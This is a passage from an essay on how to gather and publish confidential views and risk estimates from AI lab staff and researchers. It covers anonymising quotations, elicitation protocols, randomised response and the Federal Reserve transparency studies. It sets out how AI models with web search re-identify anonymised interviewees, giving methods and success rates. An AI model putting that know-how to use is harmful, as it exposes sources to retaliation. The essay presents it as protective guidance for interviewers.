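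The choice of categories can change a result too. Field and colleagues report in their abstract that 17 of 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable research systems for internal use. In the results section, 20 participants gave a clear answer to a similar question. Ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release and six gave mixed answers. The figure of 17 may include people who expected some of both, but Field and colleagues don't explain the difference. The abstract also lists power concentration among the most common concerns, although it appears in only six transcripts. The concern that automated research would amplify other risks appears in 18, and the concern that society would fail to adapt in time appears in 17.

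The 19 interviewees outside the count of six may also have been concerned about concentrated power, because the topic may not have come up in every interview. *Big Picture AI Safety* gives the same warning about its own totals.

### What the 25 researchers thought

Twenty of the 25 interviewees named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Sixteen also expressed technical doubts about explosive growth, so many of them must have thought the risk serious despite those doubts.

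Lab researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvements. Academics were more divided, and several thought it would need fundamental breakthroughs. Most participants who had little concern about the risks were academics.

All the current lab researchers said that they regularly discussed the subject at work and were encouraged to do so. Academics described a colder reception, and one said that anybody who raised it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Confidentiality on this topic may therefore have mattered more to academics than to lab staff, even though lab staff usually have more to lose by talking.

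Participants disagreed about why the two groups think differently. One former lab researcher said people inside the labs had watched sceptical arguments turn out to be false. Others pointed out that believers are more likely to join a lab, or that labs have a financial incentive to exaggerate. The interviews can't settle this. They included seven current lab researchers and nine academics, so replacing a couple of guests would have changed the pattern.

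#### What the low acceptance rate means

Fewer than 14% of the people invited took part. The share of all invitees who consider automated AI research one of the most severe risks could be anywhere from 11%, if none of the 157 non-participants share the majority's view, to 97%, if all of them do. Both extremes are implausible, but the interviews are not enough to determine the true share.

People who think an intelligence explosion is nonsense had little reason to spend an hour discussing it, which probably inflated the 80%. But some of the most worried lab employees may have declined because they feared for their jobs. The authors don't report how many of the 182 worked at frontier developers, so readers can't tell whether lab staff refused more often than academics. They warn that their sample was not random and that they make no claim about consensus. The interviews are better evidence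 of the reasons researchers give than of how many hold a view.

### Removing identifying details

Field and colleagues replaced names with pseudonyms and described most lab participants only as research scientists at a frontier company. But an appendix names one student's university and one professor's country, which their table of participants omits. Before publication, an interviewer should search the whole document for each participant's number and read everything attached to it as a stranger would. The numbers are also a risk because they let a reader combine small clues from several quotations. An interviewer can leave the number off a sensitive quotation, but then readers can't tell whether it comes from someone already quoted.

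Here is an invented quotation, attributed to "a former frontier-lab research scientist":

> I left in March 2025, just after they moved our monitoring team into the product division. By then we all called the Thursday safety review "the car wash", because everything came out of it looking good.

A stranger could identify the speaker in four steps. The numbers are also invented.

| Clue | Where to look | People who still fit |
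|---|---|---|
| Former research scientist at a frontier developer | Professional profiles and lists of authors | 1,200 |
| Left in March 2025 | Dates on the profiles | 40 |
| Worked on monitoring | Papers and conference talks | 5 |
| Calls a safety review "the car wash" | A podcast on which one of the five made the same joke | 1 |

Former colleagues wouldn't need the first three steps. Anyone who attended the Thursday reviews would recognise the joke and might remember who started it.

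A safer version would be, "A former safety researcher at a frontier developer said that staff had come to regard internal safety reviews as a formality." This keeps the finding and some indication of how the speaker knows, but it omits the date, so readers can't tell whether the company has since reformed its reviews. The interviewer could add "within the past two years" if enough people left during that time.

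#### How AI has made identification cheaper

Li used an AI model with web search on the 125 interviews with scientists in Anthropic's collection. In 24 of them the scientist mentioned published work, and the model found the publication in six cases. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Until recently, a search like this took hours of skilled work. Some participants had given the decisive details only in reply to follow-up questions, so asking for the details that make testimony credible can also make it easier to identify the speaker.

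In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues also identified participants in that collection, along with pseudonymous users of the technology forum Hacker News. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) reports that Lermen's team identified nine of 33 scientists. Wen and Li then examined all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. Most participants remained unidentified. Like many lab researchers, the scientists had published their work, and they were much easier to identify because they described it.

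Deleting names from an interview does not ensure that the interviewee stays anonymous. Wen and Li created 822 artificial interviews based on real people whose identities they knew, and tested how well AI models could identify those people. They then took a sample of the interviews where models had succeeded and masked the names of people, places and organisations. At least one model still identified 85.3% of them. These people had introduced themselves on a public forum and linked to their own web pages, so they were easier to find than many lab employees would be. The models also had whole transcripts, which contain more clues than a few quotations would.

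When Wen and Li replaced identifying details with plausible false ones, the models' average accuracy halved. Doing this in an interview would deceive readers about the source, so vaguer details are better than false ones. The method in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) first separates the main topic of an interview, which readers need in detail, from background that the editor can generalise. A model then lists phrases and combinations of phrases that somebody could search for online. An interviewer can do this by hand or with a model running on her own computer, and then try the searches.

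Interviewees who are anonymous today may become identifiable later. Li points out that scientists who described unfinished projects will be easier to identify once their papers appear. The helpers who anonymised Gates's transcripts could hardly have prepared for tools like these, and nobody can withdraw the copies readers have already downloaded.

### Letting people review their quotations

Participants should see each of their quotations with the speaker description and surrounding text, as at a workshop. Emailing these creates a written link between a person and her words, so reading them aloud over the phone may be safer. If a participant doesn't reply, the interviewer should leave out anything sensitive.

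Participants who review their quotations can also soften them. An engineer who called her team's monitoring "useless" may decide the next morning that it "has limitations". The interviewer should accept any change that protects her identity or corrects a fact. If she only wants to soften her opinion, he can ask whether she has changed her mind or is worried about being recognised. If she is worried about being recognised, a vaguer description of her may let him keep the stronger words. He can't publish the original without her permission, but he can report how many participants withdrew or weakened a quotation.

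### Interviews without a published protocol

Sun interviewed people as a journalist and did not try to draw a representative sample. She told Qureshi that she would not name certain people because they were "Chatham House or off-the-record contacts", but she repeated what they had said. The strictest meaning of "off the record" would forbid that, so she had presumably agreed looser terms. One of them, whom she calls very influential, told her on a walk that he cared more about what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than about what would happen to humans next year. He probably would not have said so in a questionnaire. He may have said it to other people, who could now recognise him.

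Sun checks claims about AI by talking to companies, academics, policy people, both US political parties and independent experts. If most of them agree that a risk is real, she thinks it probably isn't hype. This works well for cyberattacks, which many outsiders study, but it can't confirm what happened in a lab's internal test, because most of those groups have no way of knowing.

#### The Gladstone report

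The best-known report based on confidential interviews with lab staff is Gladstone AI's *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024). The US State Department commissioned the four-person firm in November 2022, according to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*. *Defense in Depth* drew on thirteen months of work and conversations with more than 200 people, and recommended a new agency with the power to license advanced AI development.

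*Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024) describes a report that quotes some lab staff without naming them or their companies. One worried about a lab's "lax approach to safety", and another thought their lab could not contain a human-level AI, even though it expected to build one soon. The report also states that "many" technical staff privately considered their labs' security too weak to stop a sophisticated thief.

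In *On the Gladstone Report*, the blogger Zvi (2024) wrote that he already believed most of this but thought the report would not persuade an informed sceptic. He called the testimony about inadequate safeguards "anecdata". The testimony came from three of about 200 people, and a sceptic could assume they were the three most worried. He wanted to know what percentage of those interviewed thought their lab was unprepared.

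His objection is good, but 200 is the wrong number for the comparison, because the people Gladstone consulted also included British, Canadian and American officials, cloud providers, safety organisations and security experts. Readers don't know how many lab employees there were, and three worried people would be a lot out of ten but few out of a hundred. Jeremie Harris also told Perrigo that Gladstone had become a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their organisations would avoid catastrophe, so Gladstone would have heard mostly from people with doubts.

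Gladstone also asked a handful of frontier researchers to estimate the chance of a catastrophe from AI during 2024, and their answers ranged from 4% to 20%. The question was about "global and irreversible" effects, and Zvi pointed out that an AI campaign that swung a presidential election might count. No such catastrophe occurred that year, which was the most likely outcome even under the highest estimate.

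Gladstone's authors thanked him in the comments below his post and corrected his account of the report's limits on computing power, which they had meant as examples, not recommendations. They did not address his criticism of the interviews in those comments. Leaving the labs unnamed probably helped protect the sources, but it also meant that no lab had a specific accusation to answer. When The Washington Times (2024) asked about the findings, Google DeepMind said in general terms that it took security seriously, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond.

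The authors could have answered most of Zvi's objection, without endangering anyone, by publishing how many lab employees they interviewed, how they found them and how many raised each concern.

### Checking unnamed testimony

Some claims are much easier to check than others. "Lax approach to safety" is a judgement, but the Gladstone report also contains a story, which Zvi retells, about a lab that tested poorly understood autonomous agents without any monitoring or controls. An interviewer who heard that story could investigate in several ways whether the test took place.

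The first step is to confirm that the source worked at the lab. An interviewer can compare the source's face on a video call with a recording of their conference talk, or look at a payslip without copying it. Field found many of his participants through papers and workshops, which makes an impostor unlikely. But employment shows only that a person could have known something. Someone on the team that ran a test is a better source on it than someone who heard about it from colleagues.

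A second source helps if they know about the test independently of the first. The interviewer should ask an open question, such as "How does your company monitor agents during tests?", because "Is it true that nobody monitored the March test?" suggests an answer and reveals that somebody has talked. If only four people knew about the test, approaching another of them may expose the first source, and the interviewer may have to publish with one source and say so.

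Documents can settle facts that memory can't. A test plan might show whether the lab had intended any monitoring, though not whether someone added it on the day of the test. Copying the plan could breach the source's contract, and companies can mark files so that a leaked copy reveals who opened it. The source could instead let the interviewer read the plan on her screen and keep nothing, but readers would then have to trust the interviewer's description.

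Readers don't have to rely on the interviewer alone if a trusted outsider examines the evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher, relying mainly on an internal survey of 16 unnamed staff. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that one of them had never directly answered the key question, and assumes that Anthropic would revise its report to make this clear. Ordinary readers could not have discovered this gap themselves.

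An institute could similarly ask someone with no stake in the findings to check its draft against its notes and confirm who the sources are. Participants must agree to this beforehand, because one more person will learn their names. Insiders can also seek an outside opinion before they talk to an interviewer. The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative* describes Third Opinion, a service that connects insiders anonymously with independent experts. An expert might tell an engineer that the test she saw was harmless, or that it was worse than she thought.

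Whatever checks the interviewer makes, she should describe them next to the claim:

> A current employee of a frontier developer, whose job we confirmed, told us she had watched the test. A second employee, who did not know we had spoken to the first, gave a matching account. We read the test plan but did not keep a copy. We did not ask the company for comment, because so few people knew about the test that our question could have exposed them.

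## Collecting numerical risk estimates that cannot be traced

A numerical estimate is easier to keep anonymous than an account of an event. An engineer who describes a failed test gives away details that her colleagues may recognise, but "20%" on a slip of paper could have come from anyone in the room. Organisers lose this advantage if they ask participants to say their numbers aloud.

A show of hands is the worst way to collect risk estimates. Managers and competitors see every answer and can repeat it later, and people look around before answering. It also gives little detail, since someone who thinks the risk is 6% and someone who thinks it is 90% would both raise their hands to "Who puts the risk of catastrophe above 5%?" Asking each guest to state a probability aloud gives more detail, but it exposes their exact figure, and the first figure pulls later answers towards it. The seventeen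 guests who gave their p(doom) aloud at the Senate forum faced both problems.

### Ballots and online forms

A secret ballot is easy to run and makes estimates hard to trace. Guests tick a printed range, such as "5–20%", on identical slips with identical pens, and nobody opens the box until everyone has voted. Ticks are safer than written numbers because colleagues may know one another's handwriting, and because an odd figure like 37% can identify someone who has used it in public. However, averages calculated from ranges are rough.

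Unsigned slips also don't show who changed their mind. At the imaginary workshop on monitoring, eleven guests answered no before the discussion and thirteen afterwards. Two people may have switched to no, or four may have switched to no and two to yes. If the difference matters, each guest can put the same private code on both slips.

No ballot can protect people who all agree, whether they are three colleagues from one company or all twenty guests.

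An online form suits people in different cities, but an employer may monitor a work laptop, and survey software may record when each person answered. A second round of questions usually requires a list of respondents, which makes the form confidential rather than anonymous.

### Delphi rounds and the IDEA protocol

In a **Delphi** exercise, experts answer separately, the organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts answer again. The organiser can repeat this until the answers stop changing much. The experts don't know who gave which estimate, so a junior engineer can contradict a famous professor without either knowing. But answers may converge because people dislike being far from the group, and an organiser can mistake that for agreement.

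The **IDEA protocol** (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate) is a modified Delphi method developed for Australian biosecurity. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, recommends 10 to 20 experts with varied backgrounds. The experts first make private estimates. They then see a chart of everyone's estimates under codenames, discuss the differences with a facilitator, and make a second private estimate. The organiser averages the second estimates. The discussion is for sharing evidence and clearing up misunderstandings, and the experts don't have to agree.

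For a probability, each expert gives the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best guess. Asking for the extremes first makes people consider evidence on both sides before they choose a best guess. For a quantity, experts also say how sure they are that the true value is in their range, and the organiser rescales the ranges to a common level of confidence. Suppose the organiser asks an engineer how many of 100 hidden plans her company's monitoring would catch. She answers between 20 and 60, with a best guess of 40, and is 50% sure of the range. To convert this to an 80% range, the organiser multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/50, which gives 8 to 72.

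Hemming and colleagues illustrate the benefit of a second round with an estimate of starfish density on part of the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round, every expert but one gave a best guess of 0.5 or less. The exception, codenamed LouLou, guessed so high that the average was 10.16. After the discussion, LouLou and two others revised their estimates, and the average fell to 0.32, closer to the true figure of 0.14.

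One extreme answer can distort an average of AI risk estimates, and nobody can check that answer against outcomes later to see whether it was wrong. The evidence for the IDEA protocol comes from questions whose answers can be checked. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) found that pooled judgements almost always outperformed individual ones in a study of natural resource management. This is a good reason to use IDEA to forecast how a model will perform next year, but it gives less support for trusting a pooled probability of human extinction.

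Averaging the experts' figures may not be the best way to pool them either. Hemming and colleagues acknowledge that a comparison using 73 earlier studies found that averaging performed poorly compared with combining full probability distributions. They still recommend averaging for now because it is quick and participants understand it.

Organisers need to use codenames carefully when the experts work at competing labs. If an expert codenamed LouLou defends her estimate aloud, everyone in the discussion learns who she is and can find her answers to every other question on the chart. The facilitator can prevent this by asking the whole group what could make the true figure very high. The IDEA guide also recommends publishing the individual second-round estimates, but for lab staff the organiser should use a new codename for each question or publish only the pooled results.

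### Scoring experts with Cooke's method

Averages give a careless guesser as much weight as a careful one. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, developed a method that weights experts by how well they answer test questions to which only the analyst knows the answers. For each question, an expert gives three values that she thinks the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If she judges her own uncertainty well, about nine in ten of the true answers will fall between her lowest and highest values. The analyst combines a score for calibration with a score for how narrow her ranges are, because anyone can capture the truth by giving enormous ranges. Experts with very poor calibration may get zero weight.

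Cooke's reports list the experts' names and affiliations but identify their judgements only by letter or number. Readers can see that the panel was qualified without learning who said what, and an expert who did badly on the test avoids public embarrassment. The analyst keeps the key linking names to judgements so that a reviewer can check the work. An organiser who uses this method with lab staff should set a date for destroying the key.

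The harder problem is finding test questions. Hemming and colleagues say that past performance on closely related tasks is the best guide to how well an expert will do, and that factors such as experience and publications are poor guides. An organiser could ask lab staff to predict the next model's score on a published safety test. Their accuracy would show who understands the pace of progress, but someone could predict test scores well and still be badly wrong about whether AI will escape human control. The questions also shouldn't depend on one company's private results, because a correct answer would then reveal the respondent's employer.

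### Randomised response

Each of the methods so far protects an answer by separating it from a name. **Randomised response** adds chance to the answer itself, so even someone who sees an employee's form can't be sure what she thinks. Warner's *Randomized Response* proposed the idea in 1965. Respondents used a spinner that the interviewer couldn't see and reported only whether it pointed to the group they belonged to.

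A later version is easier to run with cards. Suppose an organiser asks 60 lab employees, "Would your company's monitoring miss a hidden dangerous plan more often than not?" Each person privately draws one of twenty cards and puts it back. Fourteen cards are marked "answer truthfully", three "answer yes" and three "answer no". The probability of being told to answer truthfully is therefore 0.70, and the probability of each forced answer is 0.15. Online, people can use the last two digits of a banknote's serial number instead of a card, so the survey software never receives the result of the draw.

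Let π be the share of people whose true answer is yes. Some yes answers come from the "answer yes" cards, which people draw 15% of the time. The rest come from people who drew a truth card and whose true answer is yes, which happens with probability 0.70 × π. So:

> yes rate = 0.15 + 0.70π
>
> π = (yes rate − 0.15) / 0.70

If 27 of the 60 people say yes, the yes rate is 0.45, and π is 0.30 / 0.70, or about 43%. The organiser learns roughly how many employees distrust the monitoring, but not whether any particular employee does.

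Using the cards makes the estimate less precise. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves an estimate from the truth, is √(0.45 × 0.55 / 60) for the yes rate, or about 6.4 points. Dividing by 0.70 to get π also divides the error by 0.70, which raises it to 9.2 points. If everyone answered a direct question truthfully and 43% said yes, the standard error would be about 6.4 points. The 95% range is therefore about 25% to 61% with the cards and 30% to 55% without them. The organiser would need about 124 people with cards to match the precision of 60 truthful direct answers. The cards may still be worth using if a direct question would get dishonest answers. The next section covers the experiments on that.

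#### How much a single answer reveals

The cards protect people less than they may assume. People say yes 85% of the time when their true answer is yes and 15% of the time when it is no. If 43% of the group distrust the monitoring, a manager who sees one employee's yes can work out that there is an 81% chance her true answer is yes, which is good reason to doubt her if she denies it.

Karmakar and Ghosh (2025), in *Optimal Differentially Private Randomized Response Designs to Collect Sensitive Binary Data*, measure this with a "privacy budget". A budget of zero means an answer reveals nothing, and higher numbers mean weaker protection. The budget for this design is the natural logarithm of 0.85/0.15, or 1.73. Statisticians who publish averages typically choose a budget between 0.001 and 1. To lower the budget to 1, the organiser would have to force a yes 27% of the time and a no another 27%,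 which would raise the standard error for 60 people to about 14 percentage points.

Asking the same question twice weakens the protection further. If the same employee is asked before and after a discussion, drawing a new card each time, and says yes both times without having changed her mind, the chance that her true answer is yes rises to 96%. Organisers who use randomised response should therefore ask each sensitive question only once. Warner suggests handling questions with several possible answers by asking a separate randomised yes-or-no question about each one, but this calls for the same caution.

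The method also depends on people following the instruction on the card. Some refuse to say yes when it isn't true, perhaps because they don't want a false accusation against their employer on record. Karmakar and Ghosh mention a study of college students in which a quarter of those told to say yes did not comply. If lab employees refused at the same rate, the estimate would be about five points too low, and nothing in the results would reveal the error.

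#### What it costs in a small group

Randomised response works worst in small groups, where people most need protection. If an organiser wants to know only what the guests in the room think, a truthful secret ballot would give an exact count, so all the error in randomised response comes from the cards. If she treats the guests as a random sample of a larger group, which workshop guests seldom are, she must add the usual sampling error. The table gives standard errors in percentage points, assuming the true share is 43%.

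| People answering | Share within the group, truthful ballot | Share within the group, cards | Share of a larger group, truthful ballot | Share of a larger group, cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 17.0 | 16.5 | 23.7 |
| 20 | 0 | 11.4 | 11.1 | 15.9 |
| 60 | 0 | 6.6 | 6.4 | 9.2 |
| 200 | 0 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 5.0 |

If thirteen of the twenty workshop guests distrusted the monitoring, the cards could easily produce an estimate from nine to seventeen, so the institute couldn't confidently report that a majority distrusted it. With so few people, the estimate can also be impossible. For example, two yes answers out of twenty would imply that minus 7% of the guests distrust the monitoring.

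A paper ballot is therefore better for most workshops. The cards are worth considering for a survey of a hundred or more lab employees, especially one using an online form whose records a court or a hacker might obtain. Organisers would have few examples to copy, as Blair, Imai and Zhou (2015), in *Design and Analysis of the Randomized Response Technique*, found surprisingly few applications of the method half a century after Warner's paper.

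### How published averages give people away

Two published averages can reveal one person's answer, even if nobody sees the individual answers. Suppose an institute reports in March that its panel of 20 lab employees puts the chance of catastrophe at 12% on average. In June one person joins, the other 20 repeat their March answers, and the average rises to 15%. The March answers total 20 × 12 = 240 and the June answers total 21 × 15 = 315, so the new member must have said 75%. Colleagues who know she joined between the two reports can work out her estimate. The same subtraction works when someone leaves, or when an institute publishes one average for all its guests and another for everyone except the one official among them.

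Some of the other twenty will have changed their answers, which makes the calculation less accurate, but participants can't rely on that. Rounding to the nearest whole number doesn't help much. If 12% and 15% are rounded figures, the new member's answer still lies between about 55% and 95%. Rounding to the nearest five points would give 10% and 15%, which are consistent with any answer from about 13% upwards.

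A median, the middle answer, reveals less about individual answers than an average does. If the two middle answers in March were 5% and 10%, and the June median is 10%, readers can tell only that the new member said 10% or more. A range reveals much more, because its two ends are exact answers from two people. Gladstone's published range of 4% to 20%, for example, revealed the exact figures of its least and most worried researchers.

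The simplest way to prevent this is to wait until several people have joined or left before publishing again. The organiser can also report only on people who answered both times, as long as she doesn't publish the full panel's average too. A minimum size for any published subgroup, perhaps ten, makes it harder for both outsiders and participants to work out someone's answer. Participants know their own answers, so in a subgroup of two, each can calculate the other's.

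A stricter solution is **differential privacy**, which adds random noise to a published result. Karmakar and Ghosh define it as a limit on how much one person's record can change the probability of any result, and the limit depends on the privacy budget. In a panel of 20, one person who changes her answer from 0% to 100% moves the average by five points, so the noise has to be large enough to hide that change. With a budget of 1, the standard method would add an error of about five points on average, which is too large for a result of 12%. The error would be only a tenth of a point in a survey of 1,000 people, but small panels have to rely on publishing less.

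### Checking that respondents work at a lab

An anonymous survey attracts people who aren't eligible to answer it. If three of 60 respondents are impostors who answer 100%, and the genuine respondents average 12%, the published average will exceed 16%. The organiser has to exclude impostors without finding out who the genuine respondents are.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative, or AIWI, is a nonprofit that campaigns for protection of AI company employees. It designed an anonymous survey for staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. The survey asks how staff raise concerns and what stops them, but it doesn't ask for probabilities of catastrophe. An organiser collecting risk estimates could use the same four checks:

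1. It recruits through channels that give some assurance of who will see the invitation.
2. It looks for odd behaviour as people complete the form, such as inconsistent navigation.
3. It asks trivial questions that only someone who works inside these companies could answer.
4. It removes contradictory answers afterwards.

All the survey's questions are optional, including the one that asks for the employer's name. Any contact details respondents leave are stored separately from their answers, and AIWI advises all respondents to use a personal device and a private network.

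The checks conflict with the promise of anonymity to some extent. The organisers promise "no metadata collection" on the survey page, but say in its FAQ that they monitor metadata on survey completion. They may mean only that they store nothing that could identify a device, but an engineer who notices the discrepancy has to guess. Recruitment channels pose a similar risk. A link sent to only five people narrows the search to those five, so respondents are better protected when the link goes to a company's whole staff.

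A good insider question is about something thousands of employees know and no outsider would bother to find out, such as the nickname of a meeting room. Former employees could still pass, and one leaked answer would make the question useless. If each company has its own question, a correct answer also reveals the respondent's employer, even if she skipped the question about it.

The organiser can check employment more strictly by having someone confirm it separately from the survey. At a conference, a colleague could check each person's staff badge and let them take a sealed envelope from a shuffled pile. Each envelope contains a code that opens the survey once. The colleague knows who took an envelope but not which code was inside, and the survey software identifies each respondent only by the code. Nobody should use a code until the colleague has handed out all the envelopes, because otherwise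 someone could use the times to match a person to a form. The organiser can do the same remotely with a cryptographic "blind signature", which lets the checker approve a code without seeing it. Both methods stop the organiser from tracing an answer, but they don't stop an employee from giving her code to a friend.

Open letters have a simpler arrangement. In February 2026, Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter against military demands on their companies' AI. According to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), the organisers verified signatures and let people sign anonymously. Verifying a signature normally reveals who signed, so the organisers probably knew the identities of those who signed anonymously.

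### Letting people choose to be named

Survey organisers can show readers who took part by letting people answer first and decide afterwards whether to appear on a public list of participants. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler et al., 2023) describes a 2023 survey for the Centre for the Governance of AI that did this.

Schuett and colleagues invited 92 experts from frontier developers, academia and civil society, and 51 answered. The survey asked respondents how far they agreed with 50 statements about what the developers should do, and most respondents agreed with most of the statements. Respondents gave their views on one form and their names on another. The researchers also kept the demographic data private and reworded the practices that respondents suggested, so that nobody could recognise a respondent's writing style.

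Thirty-three respondents agreed to appear on the list and eighteen did not. Twenty-five respondents had said they worked at a frontier developer, but only 12 of the people on the list gave one as their employer (11 Google DeepMind, one Anthropic). Judging by these affiliations, about half the lab staff agreed to be named, compared with roughly four in five of everyone else. Nobody on the list gave OpenAI as their employer, and readers can't tell whether its staff declined to be named or never answered.

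The list also reveals slightly more than the participants may have expected. Nobody disagreed with seven of the statements, four of which were compulsory. Readers therefore know that each of the 33 named people did not disagree that, for example, developers should test their models for dangerous capabilities. Few experts would mind the world knowing that, but the same disclosure would be more harmful for a statement such as "my employer is reckless". The participants chose whether to be named before they could see the results, so they could not check for unanimous answers. An organiser who copies this design should show people the totals before asking whether they want to be named.

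Recent open letters suggest that people are more willing to be named when signing is less risky. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports that about half of the more than 450 people who had signed the February letter, which urged their own employers to refuse a government demand, gave their names. The July 2026 letter on pacing AI development had 1,134 signatures by 28 July. A copy of the public list in *Pacing the Frontier*, by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), shows 867 named signatories (about three-quarters) and 267 anonymous ones. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that Anthropic's chief executive signed it, and an employee risks less by signing a letter that her own boss has signed.

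## Testing whether confidentiality makes people more candid

Off-the-record elicitation is based on the assumption that people give answers closer to what they really think when they trust that nobody will attribute those answers to them. The **candour effect** is the change in an answer caused by the promise of confidentiality alone. To measure it, a researcher could promise confidentiality to a random half of a group of lab employees, tell the other half that their names will appear, and compare the answers. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on AI insiders. The best evidence comes from central bankers, who learned by accident that records of their private meetings had been kept, and from surveys about subjects such as voting and sexuality.

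### Transcripts at the Federal Reserve

The Federal Open Market Committee sets US interest rates. Seven governors and the presidents of the twelve regional Federal Reserve Banks all speak at its meetings, but only twelve of the nineteen vote. From the 1970s, staff taped the meetings to help write the minutes, and members believed that the tapes were then erased. The staff did record over them, but only after making near-verbatim transcripts, which they kept. Most members learned that the transcripts existed on a conference call on 15 October 1993, when Congress was pressing the Fed to be more open. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and from then on members assumed that the public would read their remarks after five years.

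Alan Greenspan, the Federal Reserve chairman, had warned Congress that publication would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". The economist Ellen Meade (2005) later tested this by coding the preferences each member stated in the transcripts from 1989 to 1997. Members formally voted against the chairman's proposal only 7.5% of the time, but disagreed with it in discussion about 30% of the time. She cites a similar gap at the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, where justices dissented in 40% of private conference votes and 9% of published decisions. Both gaps suggest that experts hide disagreement from outsiders even without any change in the rules.

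Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used her data to compare the committee before and after the discovery. They concluded that publication made members less willing to voice dissent. In a 2004 version of the paper, they reported this for both the interest rate and the "bias", the committee's signal about where rates might go next.

*Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) gives the raw counts for the 32 meetings before 1993 and the 32 after it, excluding 1993 itself. Voting members voiced disagreement with the chairman's interest-rate proposal 48 times out of 325 (about 15%) in the earlier period and 27 times out of 320 (about 8%) in the later one. Formal votes against him fell from 35 to 13. Easier decisions probably don't explain the drop, since the committee changed interest rates five times in the earlier period and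 ten times in the later one.

Swank and colleagues suspect that the arguments moved to informal meetings beforehand. The governors work in the same building and could easily talk in advance, while the regional presidents did not take part in those talks. Voiced dissent fell from 17 cases to 5 among governors, but only from 31 to 22 among presidents. Laurence Meyer, who became a governor in 1996, described the governors' Monday meetings as "a much truer give-and-take" than the official meeting the next day. His account shows that these discussions took place, but he arrived too late to say whether they were rarer before 1993. Dissent among governors may also have fallen because President Clinton appointed new governors during this period who agreed with Greenspan more often.

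#### Newcomers and veterans

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, avoided some of these problems by comparing members within the same meeting. They reasoned that newcomers still have to establish a reputation, so publication should affect them more than it affects veterans. A recession or a new chairman's style would affect both groups, so the comparison would mostly cancel out its effect.

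The study covers the nineteen members who were serving when the news broke, from four years before it to four years after. Software sorted the members' words into topics and used the topics to estimate how likely each member was to be openly disagreeing with Greenspan. The table compares a member with a colleague who had twenty more years at the Fed. It shows how much more the less experienced member changed after the discovery, as a percentage of the average before it.

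| Measure | Prepared discussion of the economy | Less scripted discussion of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers quoted | +48% | +78% |
| Separate statements | No clear change | −34% |
| Questions asked | No clear change | −52% |
| Similarity to colleagues' topics | −1% to −7%, depending on the measure | +5.5% on one measure, no clear change on two others |
| Estimated chance of not disagreeing with Greenspan | Not measured | +3.5% |

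In the first discussion, members presented views they had spent weeks preparing. After 1993, newcomers brought more data to it and raised subjects their colleagues had not. In the second, members had to respond to Greenspan's proposal on the spot. Newcomers spoke up less often there after 1993, asked far fewer questions and covered a narrower range of topics. The paper's interpretation is that newcomers prepared better but also conformed more.

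The evidence of less dissent is weaker than the evidence of better preparation. The 3.5% is small and comes from the software's estimate. When Hansen and colleagues used the hand-coded record of dissent instead, the newcomers' change was in the same direction but not statistically significant. The drop in questions is harder to dismiss. The Fed started lightly editing its transcripts after 1993, which could have removed short interjections, but to explain the drop, editors would have had to cut newcomers' questions more than veterans'. The researchers also repeated the test as if the discovery had happened in October 1990 and found almost no differences of this kind. Leaving out the governors made the main results stronger, so private talks among governors can't explain them.

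Newcomers also became more influential after 1993, in that the topics they raised better predicted what their colleagues, including Greenspan, discussed later. The paper concludes that the benefit of better preparation was probably at least as large as the harm from conformity. But a chairman can take up a subject that turns out not to matter, and the researchers say their result does not prove that monetary policy improved.

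LSE's *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations* (2017) reports that the share of sentences containing words associated with reasoned argument was 14.3% before the change and 18.6% after it. The increase began when Greenspan became chair in August 1987, six years before anybody knew about the transcripts, so the chair may matter more than the rules on publication.

Customs also affect how openly people disagree. Meade notes that members of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee dissented in 17% of their official votes from mid-1998, more than twice the rate at the Fed, even though the Bank publishes how each member voted. The Bank expects members to answer individually for their votes, whereas the Fed has a tradition of supporting the chairman. A company that rewarded staff for disagreeing in public would have less need for confidential workshops.

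Hansen and colleagues recommend another of the Bank's practices, in which its committee debates freely on the first day and reads out prepared statements on the second. The Bank publishes only the second day's transcript, eight years later. An AI workshop could similarly hold a private discussion and then invite each guest to submit a short signed statement. Academics could probably do this more easily than lab staff, who may need their employer's permission.

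### Promises of confidentiality in surveys

The Fed's members went from believing that no record of their words survived to knowing that the public would read them under their names. Adding a sentence about confidentiality to a survey is a much smaller change and has a smaller effect. Eleanor Singer and two colleagues combined the experiments on such promises in *Confidentiality assurances and response* (1995). They found that stronger assurances slightly improved response when the questions were sensitive, but not in general.

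Questions about an employer's safety failures are sensitive, so this finding is mildly encouraging for organisers. But "better response" can mean that more people take part, that they skip fewer questions, or that they answer more honestly. If the promise of confidentiality leads nervous employees to join a survey, this selection effect may change the results even though nobody has become more candid.

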